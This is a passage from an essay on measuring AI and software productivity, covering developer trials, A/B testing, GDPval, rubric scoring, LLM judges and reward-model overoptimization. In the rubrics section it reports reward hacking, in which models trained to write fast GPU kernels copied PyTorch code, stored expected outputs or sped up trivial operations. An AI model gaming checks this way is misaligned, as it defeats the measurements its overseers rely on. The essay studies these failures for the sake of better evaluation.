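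Nobody independent has tested these claims, but they are believable within their limits because a program can compute each number. Klarna also had a strict check on correctness, because financial regulation required the new code to reproduce results bit for bit. The baselines are harder to judge because customers supply their own, as Beyer (2026) explains in Google's announcement. FM Logistic, at least, had optimised its routes before the search began.

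Even an accurate figure may say little about money. If warehouse workers spend half their time walking, routes that are 10.4% shorter save about 5% of their time. Forecasts are less straightforward. InfoQ gives the usual score for them as WMAPE, the weighted mean absolute percentage error:

WMAPE = sum of |actual sales − forecast| / sum of actual sales.

Suppose a firm's forecasts have an error of 30%, so it calls them 70% accurate. "22% more accurate" could mean that accuracy rises to about 85%, which would roughly halve the error, or that the error falls by 22%, to about 23%. WMAPE also treats a forecast 100 units too high the same as one 100 units too low. But forecasting too high is worse for a grocer who throws away unsold fish, while forecasting too low is worse for a hospital that runs out of a drug.

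### When users, managers and auditors want different things

A billing system produces many numbers, but no single one measures what everyone who depends on the system wants. Customers want invoices they can understand, managers want faster payment, and auditors want to trace every charge to a contract. A new version that combines forty small charges into one line might please customers and speed up payment, but make charges much harder for auditors to trace.

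In customer service, people can have exact counts and still disagree about what it means to deal with a request. Suppose a support team closes 700 of 1,000 requests and a chatbot closes 800. If 70 of the team's customers and 240 of the chatbot's have to write again about the same problem, the team has solved 630 problems and the chatbot 560. A manager who counts closed requests will prefer the chatbot, but customers, who want their problems solved, will prefer the team.

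Companies have made large claims based on the number of staff that a system replaces, but this number measures volume and can look excellent while the service gets worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a customer-service organisation that claimed in February 2024 to have AI doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Over the following 15 months, the organisation backed away from the claim and started rehiring, amid what the review calls "lower quality".

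### From code to profit

Many companies avoid these arguments by measuring their developers instead of their software, usually by counting pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

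He et al. found that, among 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They do not attribute the whole increase to AI, because output might have risen anyway. To estimate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If one developer's output rises by 50% while these colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

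By this method, AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the company's April 2026 level of use. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The estimated average effect of adopting AI ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is compatible with no effect.

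Developers can inflate a count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, but here the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers also worked only slightly more days. The most ambiguous result is that bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing bugs in new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

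The drawback appeared in code review. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number without such a comment roughly quadrupled. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not collapse. But maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed their tests, and a company that reads less of its code will find fewer such problems before they matter.

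Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. Even the higher amount is small compared with an engineer's salary, so whether the company gained depends mostly on what the extra changes were worth to its customers, and He and colleagues had no measure of that.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers. Nearly everybody has access to AI now, so developers who have not adopted it make a poor comparison group. The researchers instead matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They then estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside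 the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

A manager could use the same data to report correctly that AI had raised output by 180%, counting commits, or by 30%, counting releases. Every row covers the same developers, so the decline does not come from comparing different people.

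Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, *A*, and human effort, *H*. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. With equal weights, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the output of a stage is

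*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling *A* while human effort stays the same raises *Y* only to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code cannot raise it above 1.26. A company in this position would gain more from faster reviews than from a better code generator. This estimate depends on the model and would change if AI took over more of the later stages.

Users gain nothing from a release they never install, so Demirer and colleagues looked at new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. More of the new applications have very few users. They may be poor, or users may not have discovered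 them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

These marketplaces also leave out most business software, because firms do not publish internal systems such as billing in app stores. Some of the missing gains could be in that software. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. Of these, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Software built this way would not appear in a marketplace, but it could save the firm a licence fee, minus the cost of maintaining it.

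If these savings were large and common, they should eventually show up in profits. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any part of their organisation's operating profit to it. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39% a year earlier in the same McKinsey series, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Over that year, the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%.

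The share of respondents answering "yes" can stay flat while AI's effect on profit grows, because a firm in which AI's contribution rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count as a "yes" in both years. However, the share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%. A more serious problem is that respondents were estimating what their firm would have earned without AI, which few can know. Respondents in the 6% were twice as likely as others to work for firms with a set procedure for measuring AI's impact. This may be because measurement helps firms profit from AI, or only because it helps them notice the profit.

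The figures from these sources cannot be read as tracing one group of firms from code to profit. Only Demirer and colleagues measured several stages for the same developers, and their data stop at the release. The McKinsey figures are opinions from a different group of people. Still, the direction is the same in each case, and a firm that has measured only a rise in the code its developers write should not assume a similar rise in anything its customers or owners care about.

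### Testing a change on customers

A company can estimate the effect of a change by running a controlled experiment, which software firms call an A/B test. A program randomly assigns each visitor to the old version or the new one. If an online shop instead gave everyone a new checkout page in December and compared sales with November, it would attribute the extra Christmas sales to the page. Random assignment puts Christmas shoppers in both groups, so the groups differ only by chance and in the page they see.

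The company must also choose the measure that decides the test, called the overall evaluation criterion. The people concerned agree on it before they see any results. Otherwise, somebody who wanted the change to succeed could look through the results for a favorable measure and claim it was the one that mattered. If a firm tests a useless change and then looks at 20 unrelated measures, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

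For the billing system, the criterion might be the share of invoices that customers pay within 30 days without querying them. This reflects some of what both customers and managers want. But a system could also raise this share by threatening customers with late fees, so the company adds guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the main criterion. These could include the number of customers who cancel and the share of charges that an auditor can trace to a contract.

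Guardrails make agreement easier because the auditors only have to say what they will not accept, not how many days of faster payment a lost record is worth. They still have to agree on which concerns deserve a guardrail, and to weigh rival goals whenever a useful change makes one of them slightly worse.

Companies often approve a change if the test shows no significant worsening on a guardrail, but a test with too few people will rarely show one even when the harm is real. A better rule is to state in advance the largest harm the company would tolerate, and to approve the change only if the results rule out anything larger. Measuring the guardrail that precisely can take more people than the main criterion needs.

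The number of people required is the main obstacle to using such tests inside an automated search. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the smallest difference the company wants to detect and *σ*² is the variance, a measure of how much individual results differ. The 16 follows from two conventions, a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. More exactly, it is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.

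Suppose that 5.0% of visitors buy something and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5.1%. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The difference *δ* is 0.001. Each group therefore needs about

16 × 0.0475 / 0.001² = 760,000 visitors.

Testing every candidate this way in a search like Klarna's, with 6,000 candidates, would take more than 4.5 billion visitors, over half the world's population. Because *δ* is squared, larger effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.5% takes only about 30,000 visitors per group. But most candidates in a long search differ only slightly from their parents, so a search that could detect only large effects would miss most of its progress.

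Even a company with enough visitors would get false winners. If none of the 6,000 candidates were any better than the old version, about 150 would still appear significantly better, because 5% of the tests would give false alarms and half of those would favour the candidate. The loop would keep these candidates and build on them.

A workable compromise is to use an inexpensive score to guide the search and test only the finalists on customers. Google made a similar compromise with its job-scheduling formula. To test three finalists against the old version, the shop needs about 3 million visitors. The test also provides evidence about whether the inexpensive score predicts customer results. If candidates with good scores repeatedly fail with customers, the firm should repair the score before searching further.

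Many makers of business software cannot do even this. A firm with 300 business customers could put 150 in each group. By the same formula, a rate of 5% would have to rise to about 12% before the firm could expect to detect the change. An improvement of a few percent might be worth a great deal to the firm, but it would need other ways to detect one, such as measuring something that varies less or counting events that occur many times per customer.

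### Trials with developers

The same method can show whether AI makes developers faster, but the results depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do a complex task like those they do at work. AI shortened the time by about 21%, though the margin of error was wide. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found, in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, that AI raised the number of tasks completed by 26%. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that other field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests.

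An assigned task may not resemble a developer's own work, and a count of completed tasks can rise because people have started dividing their work differently. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The developers first listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the list already existed, a developer could not make AI look better by splitting a task in two.

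Becker and colleagues estimated the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

allowing for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The time included any corrections after another developer had reviewed the work. Somebody who used AI to write a hasty draft therefore had to count the hours spent repairing it.

AI made the work slower. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted 76 minutes with it before the study and estimated 80 afterwards. The measured time was 119 minutes. Experts predicted no better than the developers, with economists expecting about 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

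The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The projects were large and mature, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. He and colleagues later found the smallest gains in their company's oldest code, which fits the idea that AI helps less in large, mature projects. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' sense of their speed and their measured speed is a reason to doubt any estimate of speed that rests on asking people, even people who have just done the work.

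*Vibe Coding* reports a similar pattern across the literature. Self-reported and company-reported gains are the highest and independent measurements are the lowest, with about 70 points between the extremes. The review says that a self-study by Anthropic and METR's trial differ only in measurement method, because both concerned AI models of about the same age. But they also involved different developers working on different code, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

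METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the original developers took 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR regards even these figures as unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

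Developers can distort a trial's result by withholding the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. Using AI on everything would save 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure no saving, even if the researchers assign the remaining tasks at random. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to put up with the tedium of working without AI.

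Visitors to an online shop cannot distort a test in this way, because they do not choose which checkout page they see and rarely know that there are two. Employees who use a firm's billing system are in much the same position as METR's developers. If they like the new version, they may save their awkward invoices for the days when they can use it.

METR is considering several replacements. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop people from holding tasks back, but it would bring back the artificial tasks that the first trial was designed to avoid. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would prevent selection among tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also run shorter experiments and pay more.

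Even the time spent on a task has become harder to define now that some developers run several AI agents at once, because they often do something else while an agent works.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measurement of time would not show whether the work was worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it.

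A gain in speed can differ from a gain in value because people take on different work when some of it becomes easy. Suppose an analyst spends 20 hours a week on a report that her managers rely on. With AI, she also builds a dashboard in two hours that would have taken her 20 by hand. She has done 40 hours' worth of work in 22, a gain in speed of 1.8 times. If nobody opens the dashboard, the value of her week has not changed. The gain in speed can also understate the gain in value, when AI makes possible a valuable project that she would never have attempted without it.

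The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two of the questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

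Estimating time savings from records of the work avoids relying on people's memories, but it doesn't show how much value the work created. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from the records of seven METR employees that Claude Code had made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain, because doing a task ten times faster does not always create ten times as much value. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have needed to do their work by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 8% of their working days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls this an upper bound on the time saved, because without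 AI the contributors would have built less, or built it differently.

Finding out what people would give up to keep a tool can get closer to measuring its value. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access to AI. METR puts little weight on this answer, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking the tools away for a month from some of the people who answer, so that they have a reason to think before naming a price.

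## Can human judgement be turned into a score?

A software firm with 300 business customers has too few to detect a small improvement by experiment, and its staff may be unable to write down what would make an invoice screen better. But they can usually compare two versions and pick the one they prefer. The firm can turn these choices into scores, and it can do the same with checklists and language model evaluations. The scores are good enough for many comparisons, but an automated search can raise them without improving the work.

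### From choices to a scale

Marks out of ten are hard to compare, because one person's 7 is another person's 5. A pairwise comparison avoids this by asking only which of two results is better. Statisticians usually convert such choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version a strength *s* and assumes that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

Two versions of equal strength each win half the time. Suppose experts prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are three to one, so the difference in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. If experts also prefer B to C in 75 of 100 comparisons, A is about 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that A would win nine times out of ten. This estimate doesn't require comparing A with C directly, which matters in a large search because 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs.

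With 75 wins in 100 comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 83%. The model also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. If experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices. A 75% win rate also doesn't show whether the experts were hesitant or wanted different things.

Many AI rankings express strength in Elo points, a unit from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 1.10 in strength is about 191 points.

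### A formula fitted to experts' choices

Only versions that somebody has already compared have a Bradley-Terry strength, so it cannot be used to score a new candidate. Google Cloud suggests fitting a formula to an expert's choices between pairs, and that formula can score new candidates. A logistic regression finds the formula that best predicts the expert's choices. The method is called conjoint analysis, and market researchers use it to find out how buyers weigh price against quality.

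For the invoice screen, the firm might measure how many clicks an invoice takes and what percentage of invoices contain an error. The strength of a version is then

*s* = *w*₁ × clicks + *w*₂ × error percentage.

The regression chooses the two weights that make the experts' choices as probable as possible. In the simplest case, the versions in a pair differ in only one respect. If they differ by two clicks and the experts choose the shorter version 73% of the time, the odds of 73 to 27 correspond to a difference in strength of about 1, so each click is worth −0.5. If they differ by half a percentage point in error rate and the experts choose the more accurate version 73% of the time, each percentage point is worth −2. Real pairs usually differ in both respects, and the regression separates the two effects.

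Now suppose the search proposes a version that saves three clicks but adds one percentage point of errors. The change in strength is

(−0.5 × −3) + (−2 × 1) = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5,

and the probability that an expert would prefer the new version is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38%. The loop should reject it. The weights also imply an exchange rate of four clicks for one percentage point of errors. The firm's accountants can look at that rate and object to it, which they could not do with a manager's unexplained preference.

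The formula gives the same candidate the same score every time and takes almost no time to run. But it covers only the features someone chose to measure, so a version with confusing labels scores no lower unless the labels cause errors. It can also mislead when versions differ more than those the experts compared. Suppose the experts only saw versions that differed by up to four clicks. A version that saves ten clicks and adds two points of errors would gain 5 − 4 = 1, and the formula would predict that experts prefer it 73% of the time. If it saves those clicks by removing the page where clerks check the total, the experts might well all reject it.

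### Comparing whole pieces of work

A legal memo or a set of slides varies in too many ways for a formula with two features, so OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has professionals compare finished work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they selected the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mostly of computer work, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product by a human expert. At least three people reviewed every task.

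OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. For each one, experts in the task's occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took more than an hour.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. A reader who mixes the two measures could mistake a change of definition for progress.

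The comparisons were not fully blind, because the writing could hint at which model produced it. OpenAI's models used many long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader with an opinion about AI could have let these clues influence their judgement.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. The experts most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings and preferred it to the human work in 23%. A single lost comparison can therefore reflect anything from a dangerous mistake to a difference of opinion.

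The study also shows how much of the cost lies in judging. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. But checking a piece of work took 109 minutes. If an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the task by hand whenever the result is not good enough, the expected time is

model time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes,

where *w* is the model's win rate. With GPT-5's rate of 39%, the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. This estimate is somewhat unfair to the model, because an expert could often repair weak work instead of starting again.

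GDPval also removes some of the difficulty of unclear criteria, because each request describes the task in full. In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required.

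### The latest GDPval results

Most newer figures come from other versions of the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. This figure, which comes from OpenAI, is only the difference between the two models' scores, so it does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with professionals.

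Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the 220 public tasks with language models as judges. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 Elo points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are effectively tied, because the margins of error are about 26 points and, by the usual Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the company fixes at 1,600 points, would lose to Claude Opus 5.5 about 82% of the time.

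None of this shows how often a professional would prefer the leader's work to a colleague's. According to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru, the June 2026 version of the ranking set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points. The current version uses another AI model as its reference point. Even the earlier scale measured how often language models preferred a model's work to a human's, which is not what OpenAI's original study measured.

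People also disagree about which tasks a benchmark should include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of economic output, because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scores 12% on their own benchmark, but a company that wants to know whether AI can do its accounts will learn little from that score.

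### Splitting a vague aim into a checklist

A pairwise comparison shows which result people prefer but not what to change. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, and it divides the aim into questions that a grader can answer one at a time. Suppose a firm wants helpful replies to customers who dispute an invoice. A grader cannot apply "helpful" consistently, but can check whether a reply does the following:

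| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the disputed charge | Essential | 1.0 |
| States the correct amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says when the firm will decide | Important | 0.7 |
| Avoids promising a refund before anyone has checked | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Stays under 150 words | Optional | 0.3 |

The items are invented, but the weights are those that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used to train a model. Their score is the total weight of the criteria that a reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

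score = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. A reply that gets everything right except the date and the length scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. So does a reply that gets everything right except the amount. Most customers would rather have a long reply with the correct amount than a short one with the wrong amount, so the firm should either raise the weight on accuracy or give a wrong amount no credit at all.

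HealthBench, a test of medical advice, applies the same idea on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. An average score can hide a single bad reply, such as one that fails to send a patient to hospital.

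Some rubrics therefore require a perfect result. GDP.pdf, a test of work with long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts. If failures on different criteria were independent, that would correspond to meeting each criterion about 91% of the time. A headline could correctly use either figure, but 31% is more relevant to a customer who has to rely on the whole document.

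### Training on a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model learns better when its answers are scored with a rubric than without one. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning. For each medical question, the model wrote 16 answers, an LLM judge scored them, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. In others, the judge also received a rubric specific to that question. The table shows how models trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts performed on 1,000 others.

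| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. It raised the score by almost eight points without a rubric, about as much as a rubric did without a reference answer. The weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which is too small a lead to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even this method significantly outperformed it. Rubrics written by a language model worked about as well as physicians' rubrics, as long as the model had a good answer to work from.

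HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. Their results on multiple-choice science questions are less vulnerable to this problem because the answers are either right or wrong. On those questions, rubric training beat the plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

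A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than a rubric written for each question. This makes it harder for a firm to score thousands of different replies, because a person or a model has to write a rubric for each kind of request, and the rubric will be only as good as the writer's knowledge of what can go wrong.

Rubrics can also supplement a number that a program already computes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes research in which combining computed and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. GPU kernels are a good example. When researchers rewarded models only for correct and fast kernels, some learned to copy the PyTorch code, store the expected output, or speed up one trivial operation in a whole network.

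Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, therefore had a language model grade each kernel from 1 to 5 on honesty, engineering, how much of the program it covered, and obedience to instructions. CUDA experts designed the criteria. A formula converts the four grades into a number *r* between −0.5 and 0.5, and a correct kernel without major cheating earns

reward = (speed-up + 0.3) × (1 + *r*), up to a maximum of 5.

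A kernel that is 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch and gets top grades scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. One that is 2.4 times as fast and gets the lowest grades scores only 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35. This makes sense if the faster kernel sped up one trivial operation, but if the judge misunderstood a simple and excellent kernel, the scores would train the model to prefer the worse one. The risk is greater because Li and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge and as the starting point for the programmer. Their finished system solved nearly all of its test tasks, and its kernels ran 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch in eager mode, but it also had separate agents for planning and checking, so the rubric accounts for only part of this result.

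### How well language models judge

In GDPval, an automated grader chose the same piece of work as a human expert in 66% of cases, while two human experts agreed with each other in 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues correctly describe the grader as only five percentage points below the experts. That gap needs interpretation, because two judges tossing coins would agree half the time.

We can estimate how often the experts and the grader are right if we assume that each comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and judges make mistakes independently. If an expert is right with probability *q*, two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The experts' 71% agreement rate then gives *q* ≈ 0.82, and the grader's 66% agreement with an expert implies that it is right about 75% of the time. The majority of three experts would be right in about 92% of cases. Asking one language model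 three times would help much less, since it is likely to repeat the same mistake. If the experts disagree about what good work is, there is no single right answer and the calculation does not apply.

A rubric makes judging easier. Gunjal and colleagues gave AI judges of different sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had altered to make it worse. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. An altered answer may be easier to spot than the weaker of two genuine attempts, so these results probably overstate the judges' accuracy.

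Language models also tend to err in particular directions. For example, a model acting as judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. The usual remedy is to ask it twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count a tie if the verdict changes. This takes twice as many judgements, but the share of verdicts that change shows how much the order matters.

Length is harder to deal with. Gunjal and colleagues warn that scores learned from people's preferences often reward long answers and tidy formatting. A rubric can also reward length, because an answer that mentions twenty possibilities is more likely to include the one that earns points. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra therefore gives the model a length-adjusted score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody has to decide how much to deduct for an extra sentence, and an emergency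 doctor and a worried patient might choose different amounts.

It is often unclear whether a judge is responding to length or to quality. On an earlier version of the GDPval ranking, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, while Sol took 45. Astra may have done less thorough work, or the judges may have preferred more elaborate files. Human experts could help settle this by comparing a sample of the same files.

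Language models may also prefer work in their own style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour text they have written. Removing names from the files would not prevent this, just as it did not hide the long dashes from GDPval's human graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a partial remedy for another of its tests, AA-Briefcase. The judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the company assigns one to each decision at random, in equal proportions. Each rubric item keeps the same judge throughout, so a strict judge is equally strict with every model. A panel cannot remove a preference that all three judges share, such as one for long answers.

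AA-Briefcase also corrects its Elo ratings for unreliable judges, using a method called Crowd-BT. If a judge has reliability *η* and the better piece of work should win with probability *p*, the usual form of the method assumes that the judge picks it with probability

*η* × *p* + (1 − *η*) × (1 − *p*).

With *η* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.75, the judge picks the better work 70% of the time. An analyst who ignored the judge's mistakes would estimate the true rate as 70% instead of 75%, and so underestimate the difference in quality. The correction accounts for random mistakes but not for a shared bias, because a judge who always prefers longer work looks perfectly reliable.

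### What a search does to a learned score

A score with modest errors can work well for ranking ten existing products but badly for guiding a search through 10,000 new ones. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally and independently. The candidate with the highest score will usually be good, but on average half of its lead over a typical candidate will be error.

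A search can find features that reliably raise the score but make the work worse. This is a more serious problem than luck, which only makes progress look larger than it is. If experts liked short invoice screens because the short ones they saw were also clear, a formula fitted to their judgements would give shorter screens higher scores. A long search could then remove useful information line by line, raising the score each time.

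Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not afford to ask people about every answer, so they used a large "gold" model in place of human judges. It chose the better answer from each pair, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores and checked how the gold score changed.

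In one method, the language model wrote *n* answers and the researchers kept the one that the small model scored highest. The small model's score kept rising with *n*, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. The change in the gold score was close to

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, *α* describes how useful the learned score is at first, and *β* describes how quickly it stops being useful. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3, values chosen here for illustration, the gold score rises by 0.76 when *n* is 10 and by 0.82 when *n* is 100. The gain falls to 0.40 when *n* is 10,000 and to 0.09 when *n* is 100,000. A team that watched only the learned score would see steady progress throughout. Larger versions of the small model, trained on the same kind of choices, delayed the decline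 but did not prevent it.

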